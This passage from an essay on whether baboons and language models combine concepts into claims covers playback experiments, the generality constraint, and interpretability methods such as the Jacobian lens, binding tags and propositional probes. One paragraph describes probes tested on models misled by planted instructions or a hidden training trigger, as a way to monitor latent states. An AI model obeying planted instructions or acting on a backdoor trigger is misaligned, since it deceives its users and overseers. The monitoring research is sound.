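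Simple familiarity has more trouble explaining the results in *Hierarchical classification by rank and kinship in baboons* (Bergman, Beehner and colleagues, 2003). Ranks within families are as stable as ranks between them, so B3 threatening B1 should sound about as unfamiliar as C3 threatening B1. But only the reversal between families got a strong response, and the researchers had chosen families of different sizes so that distance in rank would not explain it. A baboon relying on familiarity would also have to memorise many pairs, since 20 females form 190 pairs and 25 form 300, whereas one that knows the rank order needs to remember only one position for each female.

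The weak response to reversals within a family is also awkward for Seyfarth and Cheney. They explain that a reversal between families matters more, because it could change the standing of two whole families. This is plausible, but if baboons respond only to reversals that matter, we can't tell from their weak response to B3 threatening B1 whether they noticed who was threatening whom.

Experiments on kinship provide another kind of evidence. When two unrelated females sitting together heard a simulated fight between a relative of one and a relative of the other, they looked at each other. In the following minutes, the higher-ranking female was more likely than usual to displace her neighbour. In another experiment, a female who had recently been threatened heard a friendly grunt from a relative of her attacker. During the next hour, she was less submissive towards both the attacker and that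 relative, but not towards the rest of their family. To react like this, she had to connect who had attacked her, who had grunted and how the two were related. A learned association between two sounds doesn't explain that, although several associations between individuals might.

### How freely concepts must recombine

Even if a baboon can represent that Sylvia is threatening Hannah, some philosophers would ask whether it can also use SYLVIA in other thoughts. Gareth Evans set out the generality constraint in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Under this constraint, a thinker that can think that *a* is F must also be able to think that *a* is G, for every property G it has a concept of, and that *b* is F, for every other thing *b* it can think about. A thinker with concepts of 20 females and three properties must therefore be able to combine them into 60 thoughts. If the baboon could use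 SYLVIA only in thoughts about threats, Evans would not count it as a concept.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's standard, systematicity, is that a creature able to think *aRb* can also think the rearrangement *bRa*. They treated this as a fact about minds and explained it by saying that thoughts, like sentences, are built from reusable parts. A creature that could think *aRb* but not *bRa* would be a counterexample to their generalisation, but for Evans it would not really be thinking *aRb*.

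Baboon thought is fairly systematic if Seyfarth and Cheney are right. To find it surprising that C3 is threatening B2, a baboon must be able to represent this even if it has never happened. If the ability extends to all 20 females, a baboon can represent 20 × 19 = 380 possible threats. Seyfarth and Cheney think it also extends to newcomers. No experiment has shown that a baboon can use the same concept of Sylvia in thoughts about, say, leopards or fruit, which the generality constraint would require. But we shouldn't conclude that it can't, since a baboon may have little reason to think most of these thoughts.

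The philosopher Elisabeth Camp treats conceptual thought as a matter of degree. The degree depends on how widely a creature can recombine its representations and whether it can use them when nothing in its surroundings prompts it to. Peter Carruthers, also a philosopher, argues that the full generality constraint is too demanding even for people, and that a concept need only combine with some of the thinker's other concepts. He thinks honeybees meet this requirement, since a bee can represent food as being in different directions on different occasions. Zuberbühler is more cautious about bees, since their dances might work without any concepts.

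The argument that a list of concepts is neither true nor false does not depend on Evans's standard or on Fodor and Pylyshyn's. A creature that could form only the 380 thoughts about threats would have far fewer claims than a person with the same 20 concepts of individuals, but those thoughts would still be claims. How freely a mind recombines its concepts determines how many other claims it could form, not whether the claims it has formed can be true or false. Someone who accepts the generality constraint can still object that such a creature would have no concepts to combine.

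### Thought before language

Derek Bickerton and James Hurford disagree about how much structure our ancestors' thoughts had before language. Bickerton held that the mechanism behind syntax already existed but served other purposes. On such views, early humans could think about who did what to whom even while they spoke in short strings of words without grammar. Seyfarth and Cheney's account of baboons supports the idea that structured thought came before grammar, except that they think it was first used in listening.

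Hurford, in *Protothought had no logical names*, considers this "implausibly rich". He starts with experiences that have no object, such as hearing thunder or feeling cold, and represents them by predicates that take no arguments, THUNDER and COLD. When a creature attends to something, x, it can apply predicates to it, as in GREEN(x) ∧ LEAF(x). Once the creature looks away, x is no longer connected to the leaf, and the creature remembers only that there was a green leaf, or ∃x [GREEN(x) ∧ LEAF(x)].

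Hurford leaves names for individuals out of his system because he thinks an animal can usually recognise its mother by her properties without having any idea of her as one particular individual. In one experiment, young terns greeted a loudspeaker playing their parents' calls and walked towards it, but ignored the calls of other adults in the colony. Hurford adds that people can't reliably re-identify individuals either. If someone rearranges the milk bottles in his fridge, he no longer knows which one arrived today.

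If Hurford is right, a baboon has no concept that refers to Sylvia alone, and Seyfarth and Cheney have described its thoughts too generously. But the baboon could still represent that someone with a Sylvia-like voice is threatening someone with a Hannah-like voice, and that representation would be true or false. His argument is therefore much stronger against mental names than against animal propositions. His examples of memories have a more serious limit, because each involves only one object. A creature restricted to such memories could remember that there was a leopard and that there was a dead impala, but not that the leopard had killed the impala.

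Tecumseh Fitch argues in *Animal cognition and the evolution of human language* (2020) that most species can express only a small part of what they can represent, so the absence of a call for something is no evidence that they lack the concept. The baboon playbacks are an example, since baboons have no call that means that C3 has threatened B2. Similarly, a species that never combines its calls might still combine concepts in thought. Fitch's argument removes a reason to doubt that animals combine concepts, but it is not evidence that they do.

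### Maps and family trees

An animal might also combine its representations as a map does, without anything like a sentence. Suppose a ranger's map shows ten waterholes, and a spot next to a waterhole means that a leopard lives there. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to place the spots, and each makes the map accurate in different circumstances. The key, which explains the symbols for leopards and waterholes, is the same on all 1,024 maps and is neither accurate nor inaccurate. The key therefore illustrates a concept inventory, and the map illustrates combined content.

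Camp argues in *Thinking with Maps* (2007) that a mind could think with maps. Their parts can be rearranged systematically, and someone can use them to draw conclusions, for instance that one waterhole is closer than another. But some things are easy to express in a sentence and hard to express on a map, such as that a leopard is at either the third waterhole or the seventh. Michael Rescorla adds that a spot marking a leopard on a map doesn't work quite like a predicate. Leaving the spot out at a waterhole usually indicates that there is no leopard there, while someone who simply doesn't mention a waterhole has denied nothing.

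We can call a map true if everything on it is where the map shows it to be. One could object that maps are only accurate or inaccurate, not true or false, because accuracy comes in degrees. A map with one misplaced spot is mostly right, whereas a sentence that stated everything it shows would be false. This difference is real, but the argument about lists requires only content that the world can fit or fail to fit, and a map has such content. Maps are therefore consistent with that argument, but they count against the view, implied by Hinzen's theory, that only grammar can turn concepts into something true or false.

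In *A Language of Baboon Thought?* (2009), Camp suggests that baboons represent their society with something like a family tree, in which a higher position means a higher rank. The tree needs no separate symbol for "outranks". A list of names doesn't determine which tree a baboon has in mind, because 20 females can be ranked in 20! (about 2.4 × 10¹⁸) orders, though keeping families together rules out most of them.

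A tree of ranks explains how a baboon could know that B2 outranks C3 without having a mental sentence about them. It explains less well why the baboon is surprised to hear C3 threaten B2, because the baboon has to represent an event that conflicts with the tree. The baboon might briefly imagine a second tree, with C3 above B2, and notice that the two don't match. Or it might represent the event separately, with one role for the animal that threatens and another for the animal that screams. The playback experiments can't distinguish these possibilities, because either would make the baboon look longer at the loudspeaker.

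## What concept readings from language models show

Seyfarth and Cheney had to infer what baboons were thinking from how long the animals looked towards a loudspeaker. Researchers who study a language model can record every number in the network while it runs, and can change a number to see what happens, but they still have to find out what the numbers represent.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes two kinds of interpretability. Conceptual interpretability aims to identify which concepts a system is using, such as CAT, ELECTION or GOLDEN GATE BRIDGE. Propositional interpretability aims to identify which propositions it represents, and whether it treats them as true, as goals or in some other way. Chalmers argues that identifying concepts is not enough, because a system in which KILL and HUMANS are active could be representing "Kill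 humans" or "Don't kill humans".

His example is about polarity. Commands aren't true or false, but each of these two commands corresponds to a proposition that the system could have as its goal, and the goals are opposites. The same pair of concepts also doesn't specify whether humans kill or are killed. A model processing a text about the Ice Age might have KILL and HUMANS active because humans killed mammoths.

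Chalmers holds that a system can represent a proposition without anything like an inner sentence. He thinks even a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is now 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal. So if researchers find only single concepts in a language model, that may be because their tools test only for single concepts.

### One vector for each word

In 2024, researchers commonly looked for concepts by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activity from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. They call these directions features and usually label each one by looking at the texts that activate it most. These labels can be misleading. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) concluded that one feature detects fabricated text,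 after their method associated it with "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". The feature responded strongly to technical prose, including passages on neutron capture and the Hubble constant, so a researcher looking only at those passages could easily have labelled it "technical writing".

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, use a method called the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words a layer's activity makes the model more likely to output, immediately or later in the text. They ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

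Let h_ℓ stand for the model's list of numbers for one token at layer ℓ. After the last layer, the program multiplies the final list by a table, W_U, which has one row for every token in the model's vocabulary, and so obtains a score for each possible next token. A small change to h_ℓ also changes the final list, both at the same position in the text and at later positions. The Jacobian is a table of these effects, with an entry for how much each final number changes when an earlier number changes slightly. The researchers computed it at many positions in 1,000 samples of text and took the average:

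J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here t is the position of the change, t′ is the same position or a later one, and E stands for the average over positions and texts. To read the activity at layer ℓ, the researchers then compute:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

J_ℓ converts the activity into the form it would typically take at the end of the network, and W_U turns the result into a score for every token. The function norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one. W_U has one row for each token, so the product W_U J_ℓ does too, and each of its rows is the "J-lens vector" of one token. A concept therefore has its own vector only if a single token names it. No single token names PHOTOSYNTHESIS, and the closest the lens comes to it is the fragment "phot".

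The result is a list of words ranked by score. To keep the arithmetic small, suppose that h_ℓ contained only two numbers and the vocabulary only three words, and leave out the rescaling. With the invented vectors in this table, activity of (3, 2) gives the following scores:

| Word | J-lens vector | Score | Share after softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| leopard | (2, 0) | 2 × 3 + 0 × 2 = 6 | 67% |
| kill | (1, 1) | 1 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 5 | 24% |
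| prey | (0, 2) | 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 4 | 9% |

The readout is "leopard, kill, prey", which looks like a sentence. If the activity were (2, 3), "prey" would score 6 and "leopard" 4, and the readout would be "prey, kill, leopard". The new order would mean only that the activity now favoured the word "prey", not that the prey had killed a leopard. A low score doesn't express negation either, because a model about to output "leopards do not kill for sport" needs the word "kill" as much as one about to output the opposite.

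A Jacobian from a single text mixes the model's general readiness to use a word with whatever the model is doing with the concept in that text. Gurnee and colleagues average over many texts to isolate the general readiness. This helps with finding concepts, but it leaves out what the model is doing with LEOPARD in a particular story, such as treating the leopard as the killer or as the victim. The lens uses the same "leopard" vector in both cases.

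"J-space" is the researchers' name for the part of the activity that a small number of J-lens vectors can rebuild. To get a definite set of concepts instead of a ranking, they look for a combination of vectors, usually no more than 25, that approximates the activity. They describe the result as a "discrete inventory of active concepts".

### Silent arithmetic

In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 had to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while working out 3² − 2 without writing any of the arithmetic. The researchers applied the lens in the middle of the word "crookedly". In the earlier of the layers where the lens gives sensible results, the readout contained "arithmetic" and "math". Later layers had "nine", and still later ones had "seven". In the last few layers, the arithmetic disappeared and the top entry was the rest of "crookedly".

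The numbers appear in successive layers, so the readouts show their order, but not the calculation that connects them. "Nine" followed by "seven" fits both 4 + 5 − 2 and 3² − 2, and we know which one the model was working on only because the researchers chose it.

A reading could also be a by-product that the model doesn't use. To test this, the researchers measured how much of two J-lens vectors the model's activity contained, swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged. Sonnet 4.5 normally completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, and "spider" appears in the readout although the word is not in the text. After the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the model answered 6. Swaps of this kind produced the matching answer in 70% of 50 similar questions.

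In a further test with 90 questions, the researchers used a separate method to find the activity that represented each unspoken concept, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside made up only about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it produced the matching answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the part outside. The 28% fell to 6% when they held the concept's J-space activity fixed. So this small part of the activity is important when the model has to work something out in steps.

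### Swapping Spanish for French

The researchers also gave the model passages that didn't name the language they were written in. In the example below, the passage was in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model was processing the question that came with it.

| Task | Usual output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
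| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Detect a French sentence inserted in the passage | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the name of the language appeared in the readout about as often when the swap changed the output as when it didn't, so finding the name there doesn't show that the model's output depends on it. The model must also have represented the language somewhere the swap didn't reach, because it kept writing Spanish.

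The lens sometimes misses information entirely. When the model continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right places, but no numbers appeared in the readout. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and the model answered 46. Swapping the forties for the sixties changed this answer to 65 but didn't affect where the model broke its lines. A concept's absence from the readout is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

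The model has to apply SPANISH to the passage to answer that the passage is in Spanish. The swap replaced SPANISH with FRENCH, and the model then applied FRENCH to the same passage. Whatever connected SPANISH to the passage must have remained after the swap and connected FRENCH to it too, but we can't tell what it was from either word in the readout.

One could reply that an active concept is already a small claim, just as a monkey's leopard call may mean that there is a leopard here now. "Spanish" would then mean "this is Spanish". Some readings look like verdicts on the text. When a user reported taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, the readout contained "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" before the model began to reply. For a standard dose of 1,000 mg, it contained "safe" and "safely". Because English has a single word for "not safe", one entry can distinguish the negative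 verdict from the positive one here. We still need the user's message to know that "unsafe" applies to the dose.

Other readings can't be claims about the text in front of the model. When Sonnet 4.5 copied the sentence about the old painting under instructions to concentrate on citrus fruits, "orange" was the top entry in several layers. The sentence mentions no oranges and gives no colour for the painting. In another experiment, the researchers showed the model JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was Python. "Python" rose in the readout, but a separate measure of the code's language, from which the researchers had removed the J-space, hardly changed. Real Python code raised that measure sharply. PYTHON can therefore be active because the model has recognised Python or because it is only imagining it. These readings lack the fixed link that the leopard call has to the caller's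 surroundings.

### Room for several concepts

Gurnee and colleagues estimate that about 25 J-lens vectors are active at a time. They set the count at the point where adding more vectors helps to reconstruct the model's activity no better than adding random directions. These are not 25 separate ideas, because several vectors can stand for closely related words. After the model read just the word "shark", its readout included "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean".

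Tests in which the model read lists of 80 words give a better estimate of how many ideas fit in the readout at once. When the words were unrelated, the readout at any one point contained only about six of the words already read, counting all the middle layers together. A single layer held one or two. When all the words were animals, the readout contained nearly the whole list after the first few words, including animals the model hadn't reached yet. If the list then changed to colours, the animals soon disappeared from the readout.

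These results make it risky to infer from a readout which concepts a text contains. For example, "leopard" might appear because the text is about lions. Six concepts can also be consistent with even more claims than LEOPARD, KILL and PREY were.

The researchers compare the J-space with the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes information in the brain available for speech and reasoning. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the theory's developers, find many similarities in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). They point out that 25 is well above the three or four items that people can usually hold in working memory, but suggest that the vectors often capture several aspects of one object or scene. In the same set of commentaries, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors are less certain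 that the model has a global workspace, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports replicating some of the researchers' findings on a model with publicly available weights.

The kind of content in the J-space matters more here than whether the J-space is a global workspace. A workspace could make the concept LEOPARD available to every part of the network without recording what the leopard did.

### Thinking of something and trying not to

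In another experiment, the model was told either to think about a concept or not to think about it while copying a sentence. The researchers used 40 concepts, most of them famous names such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Under both instructions, the concept reached the top five words of the readout at some point in nearly every trial, so someone who checked only whether it appeared there could not have told which instruction the model had received.

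The other words in the readout do differ. When the instruction was not to think about the concept, words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%. When the instruction was to think about it, neither appeared. In an earlier version of the model, which Anthropic had not yet trained to act as an assistant, the figures for the negative instruction were only 17% and 30%. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively suggest that the later version registers its own failure to obey, though they haven't shown that the failure, rather than the instruction, causes these words. But we can interpret "bridge" and "fail" this way only because we know the instruction, since the same two words would also fit a report that a bridge had collapsed.

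The experiment used instructions rather than claims, so it doesn't compare an affirmation with its denial. The model may also have failed to follow the instruction, as people do when they try not to think of a white bear. The wording also affected the results. When the researchers described a concept as irrelevant to the task instead of forbidding it, it appeared much less often, though still more than when they didn't mention it. The results therefore show that a concept can be prominent in the readout when its relation to the task is negative, but not that it is equally active in "leopards kill their prey" and "leopards do not kill their prey".

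The vocabulary also contains words for contrast and denial, so these can appear in a readout. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of options, such as improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap. They then started its answer with the option it had rejected. "BUT", in capitals, became prominent in the readout, although in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for that option. They interpret this as an unspoken objection. Even if they are right, "BUT" doesn't show what the objection is to. "Not" would likewise leave unclear what was being denied, as it did on the list with LEOPARD, KILL and PREY.

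An experiment on naming and avoiding gives clearer evidence that one concept can serve opposite purposes. The model read a sentence that hinted at something, such as one about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. It then had to name either the country the sentence described or a different one. For 63 items on which the model reliably succeeded at both tasks, the researchers removed the J-lens vector of the implied concept, here FRANCE, from some of the middle layers.

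Removing it from the later of these layers made the model less likely to output "France" in either task. Removing it from the earlier ones left naming almost unchanged but made the model about five times as likely to output "France" when it should have avoided it. Suppressing a different concept of the same kind, as a control, increased these failures much less.

The model apparently needs to represent FRANCE in the earlier layers to avoid outputting "France". If "France" appears in a readout from those layers, the model may be about to name the country or to avoid naming it. Knowing the layer helps a little, because the later layers seem to represent an intention to output the word. But the model follows the instruction to avoid France, so the instruction must change something in the network, and the entry "France" doesn't capture that change.

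### What the word list leaves out

So far the readouts have resembled the list of LEOPARD, KILL and PREY. The model may still have more than a list, and some of the swaps suggest that it does.

In one series of tests, researchers asked a model about the capital, language or continent of France, among other things, and each time replaced the vector for "France" with the one for "China". The model gave China's capital, language and continent. "Capital of" works like a function that takes a country and gives a city, much as KILL takes a victim and a killer and gives a truth value, and the "China" vector could serve as the input to several such functions. The swap worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of 48 with number words, perhaps because the model represents small numbers in a way that doesn't match their J-lens vectors.

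Given "(4+17)*2+7=", Sonnet 4.5 adds 4 and 17 to get 21, doubles this to get 42, and adds 7 to get 49. When researchers replaced 42 with 63 in the model's internal activity, the most likely answer became 70, which is 63 + 7. When they replaced 21 with 63 instead, it became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The effect of 63 therefore depended on which number it replaced. An unordered list of concepts would contain the same entry, "63", in both cases, so it would omit something that determines the answer. This might be the layer in which the number is active, or other activity that goes with it.

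The readout for this calculation also included "doubled". When the researchers changed it to "tripled", the most likely answer became 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. So the J-space can contain an operation as well as the numbers it applies to. But swapping either 4 or 17 there had almost no effect, which suggests that the model did the first addition elsewhere.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their lens treats the J-space as a collection of independent concepts. A readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. They think the model may well relate concepts to each other or assign them roles in ways the lens can't detect. When they gave readouts to an automated investigator, they told it to treat each one as "a bag of ideas, not a sentence".

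The missing structure might be outside the J-space, which never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activity. Many of the features outside it track details of syntax and layout, such as the variable in a code loop or the first digit of a page range. English marks the killer and the victim mainly by syntax, so the model might represent them there too. This is only a guess, and much of the activity outside the J-space could have nothing to do with who killed whom.

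Dehaene and colleagues see a hint of structure in the J-space itself. Its readouts are "spiky", meaning that a few words score far above the rest, which they would expect from a continuous system that imitates discrete symbols. They believe that people think in something close to discrete symbols, which combine into the complex structures of language and mathematics. Spikiness is much better evidence that the J-space holds something like discrete symbols than that these symbols combine, because symbols can be discrete without being combined.

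The researchers have also tried to read more than single tokens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had the model read passages that stopped just before the word, and averaged its activity at the end of the passages to get a vector. This lets them read PHOTOSYNTHESIS as one entry, but the result is still a list of words. Their "oracle lens" produces short phrases instead. A second language model proposes the phrases, another network converts them into vectors, and the second model is rewarded when a combination of these vectors comes close to the original activity. In the overdose example, one phrase was "this dosage be toxic". For a piece of faulty code, the phrases included "delete keys while iterating", which correctly describes the fault.

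"This dosage be toxic" applies TOXIC to the dosage, which a list containing "dosage" and "toxic" would not do. But a language model wrote the phrase, and language models tend to put words together grammatically whether or not the activity they describe has that structure. A tool can therefore show more structure than the model has, as well as less. The researchers reduced this risk by fixing the conversion from phrases to vectors before they trained the oracle. The phrases it found accounted for 31% of the activity on average, by an adjusted measure of variance.

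The grammar of a phrase counts as evidence only if the order of its words affects how well it fits the model's activity. If a model has just processed text saying that a leopard killed an impala, "leopard killed the impala" should match its activity better than "impala killed the leopard". If both phrases matched equally well, the oracle would have found the right concepts but added the roles itself.

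## Testing whether a neural network binds concepts together

If a language model has combined LEOPARD, KILL and PREY, its activity must differ between "The leopard killed the prey" and "The prey killed the leopard". A list of active concepts would be the same for both sentences, so researchers look for binding, the link between each concept and its role.

### Adding and multiplying vectors

Suppose a network represents LEOPARD by the vector (1, 0) and PREY by (0, 1). The simplest way to represent both at once is to add them, which gives (1, 1) whichever animal is the killer. Adding vectors for the roles doesn't help if everything goes into a single sum. If LEOPARD is (1, 0, 0, 0), PREY is (0, 1, 0, 0), AGENT is (0, 0, 1, 0) and PATIENT is (0, 0, 0, 1), the total is (1, 1, 1, 1) whichever animal is the agent.

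In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed multiplying each concept by its role before adding. Let AGENT be (1, 0) and PATIENT be (0, 1). The tensor product LEOPARD ⊗ AGENT is a matrix in which each number of LEOPARD multiplies the whole of AGENT to give one row. Its rows are 1 × (1, 0) = (1, 0) and 0 × (1, 0) = (0, 0). Working out the other products in the same way gives:

Leopard as killer: LEOPARD ⊗ AGENT + PREY ⊗ PATIENT = rows (1, 0) and (0, 1)

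Prey as killer: LEOPARD ⊗ PATIENT + PREY ⊗ AGENT = rows (0, 1) and (1, 0)

To find the killer, we multiply the matrix by AGENT. In the first case, the top row gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 and the bottom row gives 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0. The result is (1, 0), which is LEOPARD. In the second case, the rows give 0 and 1, so the result is (0, 1), which is PREY. Multiplying by PATIENT instead gives the victim.

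The answers are exact because the vectors for the two roles are perpendicular. If PATIENT were (0.6, 0.8), retrieving the killer in the first case would give (1, 0.6), which is LEOPARD mixed with some PREY. Tensor products are also large, since 100 numbers per concept and 10 per role make a matrix of 1,000 numbers. But the same AGENT vector works for any concept, so a network that can represent one claim this way can also represent its reversal.

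Language models can also bind concepts by addition if they keep the two sums separate, which is possible because they have a separate list of numbers for each token. With the four-number vectors, a model could have (1, 0, 1, 0) at "leopard" and (0, 1, 0, 1) at "prey". If the roles were swapped, it would have (1, 0, 0, 1) at "leopard" and (0, 1, 1, 0) at "prey".

### Captions that models confused

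CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, turns a caption into one vector and a picture into another, then measures how well the two match. In 2022 Tristan Thrush and colleagues published Winoground, a set of 400 test items for CLIP and similar models. Each item has two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A model that only added up the words would give both captions the same score for any picture. People did well on the test, but none of the models did much better than chance.

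Later that year Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues concluded that such models often behave like "bags of words". The models had trouble distinguishing "the horse is eating the grass" from "the grass is eating the horse". The researchers blamed the training, in which a model picks the right caption for a picture from a batch. The wrong captions rarely contain the same words as the right one, so a model can succeed without using word order. Performance improved when the researchers added reordered captions as wrong answers, which suggests that a single vector can represent order if training rewards it.

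Models had similar trouble with negation. "A leopard but no impala" and "an impala but no leopard" contain the same words, so a model has to connect "no" with the right animal to tell them apart. In 2025 Kumail Alhamoud and colleagues reported that image-and-text models often performed at chance on captions with negation, and that training on millions of negated captions helped.

These results don't carry over to models that write text, because a model can't predict the next word after "The leopard killed the" well if it ignores the order of the words before it.

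### Tags for names and facts

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models short passages in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. They then asked the models which city Alice or Bob lived in. A list of the concepts ALICE, BOB, FRANCE and THAILAND would fit the passage equally well if Alice and Bob swapped cities.

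They suspected that the model adds one tag to its activity at "Alice" and "France" and a different tag at "Bob" and "Thailand". They thought it then answered by finding the country whose tag matches the person's. To test this, they estimated the difference between the tags by averaging over 500 examples, and used it to swap the tags without changing the names or countries. The table shows how often LLaMA-30B still gave the answer that fitted the original passage.

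| Change to the activity | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Use random vectors of the same length | 97–98% | 100% |

After a single swap, the model almost always gave the other person's city. Swapping both pairs of tags restored the original matches and the original answers. Damage to the network wouldn't produce this pattern, since two swaps would then do more harm than one.

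The tags can carry over from one subject to another. When Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags in passages about three people with tags from a task about coloured shapes, accuracy was 71%, compared with 88% for tags from the original task and 31% for random vectors. If the tags are too similar, however, accuracy falls to about the level of guessing. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

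These tags mark which things belong to the same fact, but not the role each plays in it. In "The leopard killed the impala", both animals would presumably share a tag, which wouldn't show which one killed the other. This difficulty doesn't arise in the passages about Alice, because a person can live in a country but not the other way around.

A shared tag would also not be enough if a passage mentioned two cities for each person. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) give an example in which Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. They found that in Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the activity at each city's name encodes two numbers, one for the person and one for the relation, both in order of mention. Berlin is (2, 2) because it goes with the second person and the second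 relation. When they plotted the activity along the two main directions that encode these numbers, the cities formed a grid.

The researchers then posed questions such as "Sean to Perm, Jose to?", which the model can answer only by inferring the relation from the example. Shifting the relation number made the original answer less likely and the answer for the next relation more likely. Disturbing the activity along the grid's directions sharply reduced accuracy, while disturbing it along random directions had little effect.

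This is closer to a complete claim, because the activity distinguishes living in Berlin from being born there. But the relation number only means something like "the second relation in this passage". It isn't a general role like AGENT, which would apply to leopards that kill, guides who speak and rangers who listen.

### Looking up the right pair

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) investigated how a model finds the right pair. They ran the model on two texts and copied its activity at the last token from one run into the other.

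| | Pairs in the text | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann–ale, Joe–jam, Pete–pie, Tim–tea | What does Tim love? |
| Source of the copied activity | Joe–ale, Ann–pie, Pete–jam, Tim–tea | What does Ann love? |

The model's answer after the change shows what the copied activity contained. If it contained a position, "the second pair", the model should answer "jam", because Joe and jam come second in the original. If it contained the name "Ann", the model should answer "ale", and if it contained a pointer straight to the answer, the model should answer "pie". An answer of "tea" would mean that the change had no effect.

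Across nine models, the researchers found a mixture of all three mechanisms. In longer lists, with 20 groups of three items, position determined the answer near the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle. There the models relied more on names and pointers, and many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the right position. A formula combining the three mechanisms reached 95% agreement with the models' predictions.

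A model that relied on position alone would therefore often confuse groups in the middle of a long list. The mixture also makes binding hard to find with a single test, because a researcher who looked only for positions would conclude that binding had mostly disappeared in the middle of the list.

Binding gets harder when the facts change partway through a text. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used texts in which a series of operations changes the contents of several boxes. Probes of Llama-3.1-70B's activity at the final token did not find a consistent record of what all the boxes held. High accuracy can be misleading in such a test. If seven boxes hold three objects each, a probe that outputs "not present" for every object in any one box is correct for 18 of the 21 objects, or 86%, without detecting where any object is.

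### Decoding whole propositions

*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) uses binding to decode complete claims from a model's activity. If the model is given a text saying that Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist, the tool produces WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). Probes first detect names and occupations in the activity at each token. The tool then pairs the names and occupations that match in a "binding subspace", a part of the activity in which "Greg" resembles "nurse" but not "physicist".

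The researchers trained the tool on simple English sentences, but it also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. They tested it in three situations where the model's answers did not fit the text, because of instructions planted in it, a hidden trigger from training, or gender bias. The decoded propositions still fitted the text, so the tool was not just predicting what the model was about to write.

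A J-space readout might list Greg, Laura, nurse and physicist without showing who has which job. Propositional probes do show this, and Chalmers regards them as a promising but highly regimented step. The researchers choose in advance what kinds of names and properties to look for. They also supply the relation WorksAs and the order of its two places, so only the pairing comes from the network. For "The leopard killed the impala", the probes could pair the animals but would need something more to show which one killed the other.

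### Whether the probe does the combining

Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a neural network only on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which two players cover an 8 × 8 board with black and white tiles. They then trained probes that could identify from the network's activity which squares held black tiles and which held white ones. Chalmers interprets the network as representing propositions, such as that there is a black tile on square e4.

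A sceptic can reply that the moves determine the board, so a powerful enough probe could compute the board even if the network stored only a list of the moves. Similarly, a probe given "leopard", "killed" and "prey" with their positions in the sentence could learn English word order and identify the killer, even if the network had never combined the three.

The worry was partly justified. Li and colleagues had succeeded with probes that could combine numbers in complicated ways. Linear probes, which only add up weighted numbers, had done poorly. In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that linear probes worked well when used to detect tiles belonging to the player about to move, instead of black tiles.

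Let m be 1 if a tile belongs to the player about to move and 0 if it belongs to the opponent, and let b be 1 if Black is about to move and 0 if White is. The tile is black when m and b are equal. To identify black tiles from m and b, a linear probe would need weights w and v and a threshold t such that wm + vb is above t when both are 1 or both are 0, and not above it otherwise. The first two cases require w + v > t and 0 > t, so w + v > 2t. The other two require w ≤ t and v ≤ t, so w + v ≤ 2t, which contradicts the first result and means that no such weights exist.

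A more powerful probe can combine m and b, and Li and colleagues' probes probably did. So the network did keep track of the board, but the probes, rather than the network, may have computed whether a piece was black.

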